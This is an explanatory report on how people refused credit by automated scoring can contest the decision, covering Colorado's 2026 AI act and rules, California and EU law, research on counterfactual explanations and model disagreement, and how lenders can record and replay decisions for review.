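The governor signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) on 14 May 2026. It replaced a broader AI law from 2024 that never took effect. Cooley's *The New Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that the change spares banks annual impact assessments but removes an exemption for firms that already answered to a banking supervisor.

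The act covers software whose output "materially influences" a decision about a loan or other financial service, meaning that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the result. Under the adopted rules, this may include a score that the human decision-maker reviews, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026). A lender therefore can't avoid the act, as it can Article 22 of the GDPR, just by having an analyst make the final decision.

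Colorado also covers decisions that the EU's consumer credit directive probably leaves out. An "adverse outcome" can be a closed account, a materially reduced service or, in some cases, a worse price. The National Law Review (2026) reports that the adopted rules expressly include loan servicing and debt collection. However, the act excludes software for fraud prevention and anti-money-laundering controls. Banks often close accounts over suspected fraud or money laundering, so the exclusion could remove many of the closures that customers most want to challenge.

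Colorado's act gives a lender 30 days after an adverse outcome to describe the decision and the software's role in it. The lender must also explain the person's rights and how to find out the system's name and version and the types and sources of data it used. The act accepts a federal notice if it "also satisfies" Colorado's requirements. An ordinary ECOA notice does not mention a right to human review, so the lender must add to it to comply without sending a second notice, the approach Cooley describes.

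The person can then ask for the personal data behind the decision and have factual errors corrected. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* (2026) notes that this right applies even to data under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law, although the state privacy law usually exempts such data. With that exemption, the right would have been of little use against banks. The correction right does not cover opinions, predictions or scores, so Ms Brandt can have the bank correct the debt but can't use this right to make it replace her score of 574 with 612.

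She therefore needs the act's other right, to "meaningful human review and reconsideration" where commercially reasonable. The first draft of the rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), defined reconsideration as repeating the decision process with the correct data, which is the step that federal law lacks. The lender would also have had to send her the result.

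The August draft also made corrections easier. If the lender had obtained the data from someone else and had no documents to support it, the person's own statement would be enough to establish the error, whereas the FCRA requires the person to supply the proof.

The draft required the lender to use correct data in the second run but did not say whether to use the model and cut-off from the day of the original decision. As with a review under the EU directive, Ms Brandt could still be refused if the bank has raised its cut-off. The act's record-keeping rule only partly helps, because a lender could comply without keeping a working copy of the old model. Lenders must keep the records needed to show compliance for three years after a decision, and these "may include" version identifiers and logs of changes.

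The department revised the draft in October after receiving more than sixty comments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), and adopted final rules on 19 November. The revisions affected human review, so the August details are a better guide to what the department wanted than to what lenders must now do.

### What the reviewer must do

The act itself sets the basic standard for reviewers, who must be trained, have authority to change the decision, and have enough information to understand the system's purpose, limits and main factors. They must also consider the relevant primary evidence available and may not default to the system's output. The EU directive sets no such standard for reviewers.

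The August draft went further by requiring, where feasible, that the reviewer be neither the original decision-maker nor that person's subordinate, and that management not steer or punish the reviewer. It would have barred software from assisting in the review. The lender would have had 45 days to complete the review and give reasons specific to the evidence. It would also have had to record who reviewed the case, what evidence they had and the reasons for their decision.

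Where possible, the lender would also have had to suspend the adverse outcome during the review. That could protect someone whose account is about to close, but it would not help Ms Brandt, because suspending a refusal would not give her a loan.

One example in the draft allows a much more limited review. A shopper applies for a store's credit card at the checkout, the software refuses the application and the shopper asks for a review. The reviewer checks that the system worked properly, sees that the score was below the cut-off and confirms the refusal. The draft does not require the reviewer to look at the underlying evidence.

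A review like that would not help Ms Brandt, and it would be inadequate under the UK regulator's draft guidance. In Colorado, she would have to identify the incorrect debt and ask for a correction, not just ask someone to look again.

The man with the severance pay might do better than the shopper. The draft distinguished malfunctions from cases in which the system lacked important information or the person's circumstances were unusual. In cases of the second kind, a review would likely consider whether the person's own evidence changed the outcome. He could send proof of his savings and the date his pension starts. Whether he gets such a review may depend on how well he explains his request, since the reviewer would use the request to choose the type of review.

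### When a lender can decline a review

The right to review extends only as far as is "commercially reasonable". The August draft listed seven factors, none of them decisive alone:

- the type of review required
- the size of the harm
- whether the outcome is reversible
- the value of looking at the available evidence
- the lender's size and capacity
- the extra cost and technical feasibility of the review
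- the availability of qualified reviewers

The National Law Review's summary of the adopted rules mentions harm, cost, feasibility and qualified staff. It also confirms that a company declining a review must support its decision with specific evidence. This burden matters because applicants can't see a lender's costs or staffing, so they would struggle to prove that the lender could afford a review.

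The draft presumed that a review was reasonable if the harm was a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, and its examples involved housing. A refused credit card would almost certainly not qualify, and most refused personal loans probably wouldn't either.

The securities industry wanted a broader exception. SIFMA's *Comment Letter Colorado ADMT Draft Rules* (2026) asked the department to let firms deny reviews of high-volume decisions, such as credit card refusals, if reassessing them was commercially unreasonable and the notice clearly stated the criteria. Volume is a weak argument here, because a lender that refuses 10,000 people has to review only 100 cases if 100 of them object. Knowing the criteria also would not have helped Ms Brandt, who does not dispute the cut-off.

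Lenders have a better case on timing. AFSA, a trade group for consumer lenders, argued in its *Comment Letter Colorado ADMT Proposed Rules* (2026) that firms could not responsibly build a review function within weeks, because they would need qualified reviewers, training, access to evidence and a way to track cases. The department adopted its rules six weeks before the start date.

### A right that nobody can yet enforce

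The act applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, so anyone a lender refuses before then has only the federal procedures. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so borrowers can't sue a lender under it for ignoring a request for review. Until 2030, the attorney general must give firms 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed, unless it was knowing or repeated.

A federal court has restricted even this enforcement. The AI company xAI challenged the act in *xAI v. Weiser*. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that, under the court's order, xAI has 28 days after the rules are adopted to ask for an injunction. Counted from 19 November, that period ends on 17 December. The attorney general can't enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

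The order does not postpone the act, so lenders' duties still begin on 1 January. But if the motion is still pending then, a lender that refuses to reconsider Ms Brandt's application will face no immediate consequences under the act. Enforcement may also be light at first, because the attorney general's office plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber complained that this stated plan does not bind the office, and asked for at least twelve months to comply.

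### California's rules reach few loan decisions

California's rules on automated decisions, which explicitly cover lending, also start on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that a business must either let people opt out of an automated decision or let them appeal to a person who can overturn it. On paper, this appeal is stronger than Colorado's review because it is not limited to what is commercially reasonable, although it has its own exceptions.

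The rules apply only if software substantially replaces human judgement. They do not apply to a lender if an analyst understands the score, considers it with the other relevant information and has authority to decide. They also cover only decisions to provide or deny a service, and only businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million.

The bigger limit for lenders is that the California Consumer Privacy Act, on which California's rules rest, exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, including most of what a bank collects from a loan applicant. A Californian refused a loan by a bank's software will therefore usually have to rely on the federal procedures of getting the reasons, correcting the data and applying again. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) notes in general terms that Colorado's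 act applies to data sets that California's rules exempt.

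## What a challenge must show: the theoretical analysis

Neither Article 22 of the GDPR nor the EU's consumer credit directive specifies what a refused applicant must show to get the decision changed. Philosophers and computer scientists have mostly approached this question by asking what information would give someone like Ms Brandt a good argument.

### Looking back and looking forward

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish recourse from contesting. Applicants who want recourse accept the refusal as sound and ask the lender what to improve so that they get a better decision next time. Those who contest want to change the decision already made because they suspect an error, which the lender may not want found.

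The same sentence can serve one aim but not the other. "Pay off your old debt" is good recourse advice for someone who owes the money. Ms Brandt has already paid, so she can't follow it, but she can learn from it what is wrong with her file.

Huang and Grote also separate two standards of evidence. Information meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review, and the overturn standard if it is enough to change the decision. Ms Brandt's bank statement meets the triggering standard. It doesn't meet the overturn standard on its own, because she might score below 600 even without the debt. The bank doesn't learn that she qualifies until someone recalculates her score and gets 612.

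The standard for triggering a review matters more in the United States, where credit bureaus can dismiss a poorly prepared dispute as frivolous, than in EU consumer credit, where applicants can request a review without showing anything.

### The nearest application that would have succeeded

Researchers have long hoped that counterfactual explanations would help people contest decisions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed them as a way to explain a decision without revealing the model. Let x be the applicant's data and f(x) the score. The counterfactual is the closest alternative data, x′, that would reach the cut-off:

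minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ 600

The distance d measures how much the alternative differs from the real application. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input k by the amount that input typically varies, and adding up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD stands for median absolute deviation, the typical distance of applicants from the middle value. This formula tends to produce explanations that change only one or two inputs, which makes them easier to understand.

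Ms Brandt needs 26 more points. Suppose an extra €300 of monthly income would add exactly 26, while marking the debt as repaid would add 38. If the MAD of applicants' incomes is €600, the extra income counts as a distance of 0.5. The debt is a yes-or-no entry, and most applicants have no unpaid debt on file, so its MAD is zero. The formula would then divide by zero, so the modeller has to choose a weight by hand. If changing the debt entry counts as a distance of 1, the extra income is the nearest counterfactual, and the bank tells Ms Brandt that it would have approved her if her income were €300 a month higher.

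The explanation is true and might help her get a loan next year. But the bank has her income right, so the explanation gives her nothing to contest and no reason to look at her credit file. It leaves out the error only because the search found a smaller change that would bring her to 600.

Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, partly for this reason. They argue that these would direct people to the data that mattered, so nobody would have to check tens of thousands of items. Three counterfactuals might well have included one about Ms Brandt's debt, but the bank could not have known in advance that she needed that one.

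### Which errors a counterfactual can reveal

Counterfactuals are most useful for challenging discrimination. If a model refused a woman but would have approved the same application from a man, she has good grounds for a challenge, even if some smaller change would also have got her approved. Wachter and colleagues found a similar dependence on race in a small neural network they trained to predict law students' first-year grades. For one Black student, the smallest change that would have produced an average predicted grade was having a higher entrance exam score and being white.

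Getting the right counterfactual from the lender is difficult. Good recourse advice leaves out characteristics that people cannot change, such as ethnicity and age, but these are the ones that reveal discrimination. A lender can also pick explanations that suit it. A full check has to cover combinations of characteristics, since a model might show no bias by race or sex alone but still favour white men. This takes a lot of work, because ten yes-or-no characteristics have 1,023 combinations.

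A model can also be accurate in general and wrong about one person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital system that predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan because vegans often lack iron. This vegan has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to give him too much iron. A counterfactual that mentions his diet shows him which pattern to challenge, but he needs medical knowledge to do so. The man with the severance pay has an easier task, because he can explain without expert help why people without an income usually struggle to repay and why he would not.

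Counterfactual explanations are worst at revealing wrong data. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has her debt-to-income ratio wrong. She would notice the error if the explanation named a maximum ratio and her real one was below it. But such errors are more or less random, so nobody can design an explanation that reliably exposes them. Huang and Grote suggest the much simpler approach of showing applicants the data, asking whether it is correct, and rerunning the application if it isn't. For Ms Brandt, the right to see her data is therefore more useful than the right to an explanation.

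### Letting applicants run the tests

If the lender can't know which counterfactual matters, the applicant could choose it. Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of changes themselves, with help from case workers who know the law and the system. Ms Brandt, for example, could mark the debt as repaid and see whether the refusal became an approval.

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, sets out a more detailed scheme. A refused applicant would have 30 days to request access and could then run up to 50 tests on the model version that made the decision. If a change that should not matter turned a refusal into an approval, the applicant would have grounds to appeal. The lender would have to justify the difference but would not automatically have to reverse the decision.

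Stewart supports the scheme with 168 legal cases about algorithms in lending, hiring and other fields. In the cases that had ended, people with at least some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and people without it succeeded in 1 of 11. This is weak evidence that access helps people win, partly because, as Stewart points out, lawyers often turn down cases they can't prove. The coding also counts plaintiffs who could make a specific, testable claim as having partial access, so the measure partly reflects how strong their case already was.

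Huang and Grote list drawbacks for lenders beyond the computing time: the wages of case workers, the exposure of trade secrets and private data, and the risk that applicants learn to game the score. They expect people who are already well off to be best at gaming it. Stewart answers that 50 tests are too few to map a model, which may be true of a complex model but is doubtful for a traditional scorecard. If a scorecard has 12 questions with five possible answers each, someone who changes one answer at a time can learn the points for every other answer in 48 tests. A bank could limit what applicants learn by showing only "approved" or "refused", which is all Ms Brandt would need.

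Lenders could cheat on tests of their systems. Stewart warns that a firm might program its system to behave well only when tested, as some carmakers did with emissions.

### What would justify a reversal

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence should persuade a lender, by its own standards, that a decision was wrong. Suppose a bank's policy is to lend to anyone whose chance of repaying is above 90 percent. If p(x) is the true chance for someone with data x, the correct decision under that policy is to approve if p(x) > 0.9. But the bank has only an estimate of p, which it applies to the data on file. A decision can therefore breach the bank's own policy because the model is wrong, the data is wrong, or both.

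A decision can also follow the policy and still be wrong about the person. If the bank refuses 100 people who each have an 85 percent chance of repaying, about 85 of them would have repaid.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a counterfactual, even combined with sound common sense, shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant. They trained a model on 1,000 German credit records. It refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved a loan of 1,382. Asking for more money should not help, so at least one of the two decisions is wrong. But the mistake might be the hypothetical approval and not the real refusal, in which case the applicant has no claim to the loan.

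The example illustrates the logic but is weak evidence about real lenders. The researchers picked the most extreme case among the refused applicants and used a deliberately overcomplicated model. The model was correct in about 68 percent of the test cases, while approving everyone would have been correct in about 70 percent.

They think three kinds of evidence can justify a reversal: errors in the data, relevant facts that the model did not use, and conflicting predictions from equally good models.

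A challenge is strongest when the decision relied on wrong data. If Ms Brandt proves that she repaid the debt, and the bank's own model approves her with the corrected data, the bank can defend the refusal only by doubting its model, so her evidence meets the overturn standard.

The man with the severance pay has to rely on facts that the model ignored. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a lender that uses more information will, on average, make no more mistakes than one that uses less, but the proof assumes that the lender weighs the extra information perfectly. The man's bank has no model of severance pay, so an employee has to judge how far it improves his chance of repaying, and may judge badly. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that such cases usually end in negotiation.

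### When equally good models disagree

Developers make many choices when they build a model, such as which past loans to train it on, and some of the choices are arbitrary. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but make different predictions for the same person. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

Suppose a bank trains ten such models, and six would refuse Mr Lang and four would approve him. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) measures this disagreement with a conflict ratio, the number of models in the smaller group divided by the total. Mr Lang's ratio is 4/10, or 0.4. It would be 0 if all the models agreed and 0.5 if they split evenly.

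Freiesleben and colleagues use this number to show that a model picked at random has at least a 40 percent chance of being wrong about Mr Lang. If the bank should approve him, six of the ten models are wrong, and if it should refuse him, four are. This is true even if the bank reports high overall accuracy.

Disagreement alone still does not justify reversing the refusal. The guaranteed chance of error can never exceed 50 percent, so it cannot show that the decision is more likely wrong than right. Also, a 0.4 ratio that justified turning refusals into approvals would equally justify turning approvals into refusals. Freiesleben and colleagues list multiplicity as a ground for reversal, but their proof supports only a review. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend, more modestly, that firms identify people on whom models strongly disagree and involve a human.

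The ratio also doesn't show whether the bank's model is in the majority or the minority. Mr Lang's ratio is 0.2 if eight of the ten models would approve him and the bank uses one of the two that would refuse him. It is also 0.2 if the bank's model is one of eight that would refuse him. He has a better argument when the bank's model is in the minority, although the majority might share a mistake.

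For Ms Brandt, the ratio could be seriously misleading. All ten models would use the same false entry about her debt, so all ten might refuse her. A ratio of 0 means that the models agree, but the data may still be wrong.

How often models disagree depends on which ones count as equally good. In an experiment with US census data, Frohnapfel and colleagues included any model whose accuracy was within ten percentage points of the best model's, which was about 78 percent. Few banks would consider a model ten points less accurate equally good. The researchers also found that training every model on the same sample hid much of the disagreement, so a lender that varied the training data too little could get reassuringly low ratios.

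*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of predictions about reoffending, concludes that even when many equally accurate models exist, they can disagree much less than worst-case calculations suggest. To remove the disagreement, *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes adjusting conflicting predictions using data that the developers held back from training. The models would then agree more often, but they could still be wrong about Mr Lang.

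### Correct, decide afresh or make an exception

What a challenge must show also depends on the reviewer's job. A lender might ask its reviewers to correct errors, make the decision again from scratch or make exceptions. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics and found no agreement on what a review should look like.

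A reviewer who corrects errors replaces the wrong data and reruns the same model with the same cut-off. The applicant has to prove a fact, any two reviewers should reach the same answer, and the bank only has to apply its own policy properly. This is enough for Ms Brandt, but it doesn't help the man with the severance pay, because his form contains no mistake.

A reviewer who decides afresh weighs the whole application again, so the applicant doesn't have to identify an error. This helps Mr Lang, who can't know which of the models is right. National Australia Bank warned in its submission that humans who remake decisions can be biased and that others may not be able to reproduce their results. The warning is fair, even though banks have an interest in fewer reviews. If one analyst would approve Mr Lang and another would refuse him, the result is still arbitrary, because it depends on which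 analyst reviews his application instead of which model the bank chose.

A reviewer who makes exceptions accepts that the rule works in general and asks whether it fits this person. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) argues that decision-makers should not presume that a rule suits everyone, even if it is very accurate. Before applying it, they should take care to check that the person is not an exception, and take more care when a mistake would do more harm. They should consider how far the rule takes account of the individual, how uncertain it is and how much harm it could do.

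This puts the burden on the lender, whereas Huang and Grote expect the applicant to find the error. A bank can't search every application for circumstances that nobody thought of, so the man with the severance pay will have to raise his own case. Once he has sent his evidence, it seems fair to expect the bank to explain why that isn't enough.

Lenders should tell reviewers which of these jobs they have. Stewart describes appeals without clear criteria for success as a "forum without standards", and the review right in the EU directive comes close to being one. A reviewer who thinks the job is to correct errors will reject the severance pay case without considering it.

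### A human decision can lose the protection

The reviewer's role also affects what applicants can do if they are refused again. Wachter and colleagues noticed that people might lose their rights under Article 22 by using them. If a person makes the new decision, with or without the software's assessment, it is no longer "solely" automated and the article's safeguards do not cover it. If the software decides again, the safeguards apply to the new decision, even if a person checked the data first. Wachter and colleagues wrote before the GDPR took effect and could not tell which approach firms would have to follow.

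The more a human is involved in reviewing Ms Brandt's case, the weaker her position is afterwards. Suppose her bank has raised its cut-off to 620 by the time of the review. If an employee corrects the debt and the software refuses her with a score of 612, she can contest the new refusal under Article 22, but not if an analyst reads her whole file and refuses her.

A reasonable defence of this result is that Article 22 entitles her to human review, which she has had, and reviews have to end somewhere. But analysts make mistakes too, and the defence fails if the analyst merely confirmed the software's output, since the new refusal is then still automated in effect. Under the SCHUFA ruling, she may also still be able to contest the score itself.

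The consumer credit directive narrows the gap for new loans because it also covers analysts' decisions, but it leaves open whether a borrower who loses the first review can demand a second. A customer whose bank closes an account automatically can probably rely only on Article 22, and so may get one real human review but no further right to contest the result.

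## How to build a decision so that it can be reopened

A bank can properly reopen its refusal of Ms Brandt's application only if it prepared before she applied. It has to store what its software used and did when it made the decision, keep that version of the software working, and avoid irreversible steps while she still has time to object.

### What the decision record must hold

A decision record is the stored material from which someone can reconstruct one decision. For Ms Brandt's refusal, it might look like this:

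| Item | Ms Brandt's refusal | What a reviewer does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as they stood that day | Income, rent, a bureau report listing the old debt as unpaid | Compares them with her evidence |
| Source and time of each input | Application form, 9:12; bureau report, 9:13 | Finds out who must correct the error |
| Model version, including data preparation | Scorecard 4.2 | Runs it again |
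| Policy rules and cut-off | Refuse below 600; estimate monthly debt payments at 2 percent of the balance | Applies the rules of that day |
| Output | 574, refused | Checks that the rerun matches |
| Reasons | Unpaid debt on the bureau report | Sees what the bank told her |
| Recipients | Ms Brandt; the bureau, which logged an enquiry | Informs them if the result changes |
| Later actions | Challenge, review, new offer | Sees what has happened since |

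The cut-off is easy to overlook because a bank can change it without changing the model. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) describes a system that stores the cut-off with every prediction, since a reviewer has to reconstruct the policy as well as the score. If Ms Brandt's record contained only her score of 574, nobody could work out later whether the bank should have refused her.

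*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) sets out ten questions that a record must answer so that a later reader can explain the decision, know its limits, repeat it and challenge it. The table covers most of them but leaves out where a challenge should go and what the decision does not establish. The refusal establishes only that Ms Brandt scored below 600 on the data the bank had, so the bank's other departments shouldn't treat it as proof that she fails to pay her debts.

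A bank needs the full record for every applicant because it can't know which of them will later dispute their data. Brandes considers an ordinary event log sufficient when an agreed rule settles a matter mechanically. A score of 574 against a cut-off of 600 looks like such a case when the decision is made, but the log won't be enough if the applicant later disputes the data behind the score.

Requiring every field isn't enough to get a useful record. Brandes made 164 copies of three invented records and put one defect in each copy. The existing format check caught all 51 copies with a missing section and none of the other 113. It also accepted a record in which the fields for the rule, the limits and how to challenge the decision were blank. Brandes chose the defects, so the numbers illustrate the weakness but don't measure how common it is.

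Stricter checks can catch blank fields, but no check of the record alone can detect a plausible lie. To catch one, a reviewer needs a second record that the lender doesn't control. In credit, the bureau's own copy of the report it sent the lender would work well.

The bank should also write down its reasons when it decides. If it writes them after a complaint, they may be accurate, but a reader can't tell them from excuses. A language model's explanation of an old decision has the same problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes replay, which reruns a decision on its recorded inputs, from asking a model to invent a rationale afterwards.

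### Why a fresh score is no substitute

A new score can reflect events after the original decision, so it is a poor substitute for a good record of that decision. Suppose Ms Brandt's bank has no such record and orders a new score three months after refusing her, to see whether she qualifies now. The bureau has corrected the debt, which adds 38 points. But she has since applied to three other banks, only because this one refused her, and the bureau deducts 22 points for those applications. She scores 590, so the bank confirms a refusal that was wrong when it was made.

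The model may also have changed. When SCHUFA introduced a new score on 17 March 2026, about 8 percent of people fell into a worse class and 9 percent rose into a better one although their stored data had not changed, according to SCHUFA figures in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score stuft viele Verbraucher deutlich schlechter ein*. Someone refused credit in February could not use an April score to show that the February score was wrong.

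Replay avoids both problems, but the lender has to keep more than the model. *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a research prototype for assessing US loans that stores the model, the data preparation steps, the cut-off and a calibrator as separate files. The calibrator turns the model's raw output into a more realistic probability of default. For one applicant, it reduced the figure from 90 percent to 61 percent. The 23 percent cut-off applies to the calibrated figure, so a reviewer without the calibrator would wrongly classify many safe applicants as likely to default.

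An incomplete record of a decision is usually not enough to replay it. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this on investment strategies that language models had helped to develop. A flat archive preserved 43 percent of the audit evidence, but the researchers could not verify a replay for any of its 44 records. With an organised archive, they could verify all 44.

Rerunning a decision must also not repeat its effects or cause new ones. *DNative-Twin* (2026) proposes replaying decisions on an isolated copy of the system. In its example, the copy reruns a purchase decision with the recorded supplier alert, budget and policy version, but doesn't place a second order. If Ms Brandt's bank reran its decision carelessly, it could add another enquiry to her credit file or send her a second refusal letter.

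### Language models that give different answers

Given the same data, a scorecard always produces the same score, but a language model may not. A language model that looks up information can also reach the same answer through different steps.

Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed 2,957 runs of language models on invented compliance and data-handling tasks. On the data-handling task, Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three runs for 84 percent of cases but used the same sequence of tools for only 26 percent. In one case, where a trade had a negative price, the model quarantined the record in all three runs but called the tool for alerting a human only in the first. A reviewer who compared only the final decisions would have missed that difference.

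These are 2025 models, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones, but repeatability is still hard to test. If a model gives one answer 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time, the probability that three runs all agree is 0.9³ + 0.1³, or 73 percent. For eight runs, it is 43 percent. A lender that runs each case three times could easily conclude that its system is stable.

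Khatchadourian recommends recording the prompt, the settings, every lookup and every result. For a controlled replay, the lender supplies the recorded lookup results instead of fetching new ones. The lender also needs a rule for handling any lookup the model makes during the replay that it didn't make the first time.

A lender can avoid most of this trouble by limiting what the language model does. The model could read Ms Brandt's payslip and extract the €2,400, which the lender would store, and a fixed scorecard could then decide. A replay would start from the stored figure, and a reviewer could compare it with the payslip. If the language model itself makes the decision, ten reruns might produce seven refusals and three approvals. A split like this, as with Mr Lang's disagreeing models, is a good reason to have a person decide afresh, but it doesn't establish which answer is right.

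### Reviewing Ms Brandt's refusal

Ms Brandt sends the bank a statement showing that she repaid the debt. The bank logs the date, since legal deadlines run from it, and links her message to the decision record.

The bank then pauses anything that could make the customer's position worse. After a refusal there is little to pause, but the bank can keep her application open at the original price and cut-off. If it had sent a debt to a collection agency, it would need to stop the collection at once.

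Next, an employee replays the decision, which should give the original result of 574. If it gives a different number, such as 581, something is missing from the record and any further calculation is unreliable. Once the replay matches, the employee changes the debt to "repaid", leaves everything else as it was and runs the model again, which gives 612.

The employee also has to correct her estimated monthly debt payments, or she could pass the cut-off and still fail the affordability check.

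A person then considers what the model didn't use. For Ms Brandt, this mostly means checking that the statement is genuine and that she paid the right creditor. The man with the severance pay needs much more from the reviewer, because replay and rescoring both give the same refusal. If he received €30,000 and needs €2,200 a month for living costs and loan payments, he would have €8,000 left when his pension starts in ten months. The reviewer should write this calculation down so that a colleague can check it.

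The reviewer now has to decide whether the refusal was wrong and whether the bank can lend today. The refusal was wrong, because the score of 612 was above that day's cut-off of 600. Whether the bank can lend today depends on current facts. If Ms Brandt has lost her job since, the bank may have to decline the loan even though its original refusal was a mistake. If only the bank's cut-off has risen, the bank has a much weaker excuse for declining, and it should apply the old cut-off if it wants to undo its mistake.

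The decision has no effect until someone carries it out. The bank offers Ms Brandt €8,000 at the rate she would have received, changes the refusal in its own systems and tells the bureau about the error. It writes to her with the result and the reasons.

Finally, the employee adds the review to the record without overwriting the original entry. If the bank replaced 574 with 612, it would destroy the evidence of the error. It also couldn't count how often reviews change decisions, and frequent changes can be a sign of wider faults.

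### When another firm calculated the score

If the bureau calculated the 574, the bank can replay only its own comparison of 574 with 600. To have the score itself recalculated, the bank needs a contract that obliges the bureau to keep the inputs and model version behind each score and to rerun them on request. The bureau could then return a score of 612 "as of the date of application", and Ms Brandt would not be judged on the 590 that a fresh score would give her.

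*Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025) proposes a trusted intermediary between consumers and scoring firms that would produce reports explaining scores. The intermediary could help when someone disputes how a model works and the agency doesn't want to reveal the details. It would help Ms Brandt less, because she already has to deal with two firms and her problem is a single wrong entry.

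Preventing errors would take less work than reversing the decisions based on them. In *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring*, the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) wants agencies to inform people whenever a firm reports a payment default about them. Such a message would have prompted Ms Brandt to check that her creditor later reported the repayment.

Other firms may have received the wrong entry too. Article 19 of the GDPR requires an organisation that corrects personal data to tell each recipient, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The bureau's log of enquiries gives it a list of lenders to contact. But correcting a lender's files doesn't reopen its decision. The bureau could also send each lender the corrected score for the original date. A bank with a cut-off of 550 would then see that the error had made no difference, while one with a cut-off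 of 600 would know it had refused Ms Brandt wrongly.

### A score that people can recalculate

SCHUFA has made its new score easy to reproduce by making it simple. The score runs from 100 to 999 and is SCHUFA's sum of the points for twelve criteria:

S = p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₂

SCHUFA's old scoring method used about 250 data points, according to a law firm's alert on Mondaq. SCHUFA now promises that people can calculate the score from their own data without knowing statistics. mobiFlip's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* lists the maximum points for each criterion, which add up to 999. For example, a person gets up to 94 points for living at the same address for 20 years and 55 for having a mortgage.

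Payment history counts most. A person with no defaults gets 264 points, according to SCHUFA. Someone who has just settled a default gets 100, which rises to 135 after one year and 152 after two.

Because the score is a sum, anyone can calculate how much an error lowers it. Suppose a man has 500 points from the other eleven criteria, and SCHUFA has mistakenly given him a namesake's recently settled default. He scores 600, which is in the lowest class that still has a score. Without the entry he would score 764, which counts as "good". He can prove, without access to the model, that the entry lowered his score by 164 points.

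Ms Brandt's 574 can't be a SCHUFA score, because SCHUFA doesn't calculate scores for people with an open default and only tells the lender that the default exists. If SCHUFA changed the debt to "settled", she would get a score, but with at most 152 points for payment history. SCHUFA keeps settled defaults for three years, so if she repaid four years ago, the entry should be gone and she should get 264 points for payment history. The repayment date on her bank statement could therefore make a difference of more than 100 points.

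Recalculating the score doesn't reproduce the lender's decision. Lenders set their own cut-offs, also look at income, and can request additional credit data from SCHUFA, as Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) reported. Only about a quarter of SCHUFA's business partners used the new score at its launch, and some may use older scores until the end of 2028, so a refused applicant has to ask the lender which score it used.

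According to Mondaq, SCHUFA updates the data in its free consumer account at the start of each quarter, so the score someone looks up after a refusal may not be the one the lender received. Legal disputes over SCHUFA's explanations continue, and ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported that Germany's Federal Court of Justice sent four cases back to Dresden for new hearings in October 2026.

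A simple formula doesn't help people who object to what it leaves out. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (vzbv, 2026) describes a man with more than €300,000 in liquid assets and no debts who scored 695, rated only "acceptable". None of the twelve criteria covers savings, so recalculating would give 695 again. When another man asked SCHUFA to review his score, it told him that the score was correct and couldn't be changed. SCHUFA may well have calculated it correctly. vzbv selected striking cases, so they don't indicate how common such replies are.

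### A refusal letter linked to its evidence

An online demonstration from Open Provenance shows how a lender could link a refusal letter to the decision record. The fictional Anne Green applies for a credit card and is refused with a score of 698, below the cut-off of 739. The letter lists the three missed payments and one late payment that lowered her score, each with its own record number. It also gives the source of her address data and the date of the last update.

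Buttons below the letter let Ms Green request human review, contact the lender or file a notice of correction. The system adds the decision number to a request, so she doesn't have to explain which refusal she means. If record 3870 is wrong, she can name it. But the letter doesn't give the model version or how many points she lost for each missed payment, so she can't tell whether correcting one record would be enough to reverse the refusal.

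The letter also gives 3:41 a.m. as the time of the automated screening, but about 8:14 p.m. for the missed payments and the decision. This discrepancy hardly matters for an invented applicant, but in a real case a reviewer would need to find out whether the system had the missed-payment records when it screened her.

A second demonstration covers an approved loan. Applicants can see which data the lender used and which it left out, as well as when the external data arrived. They can also rerun the decision with a different answer for home ownership, which is a small, working version of the tests that Huang and Grote propose. Ms Brandt would need the same function for the debts in her credit file.

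### Checking a decision against written rules

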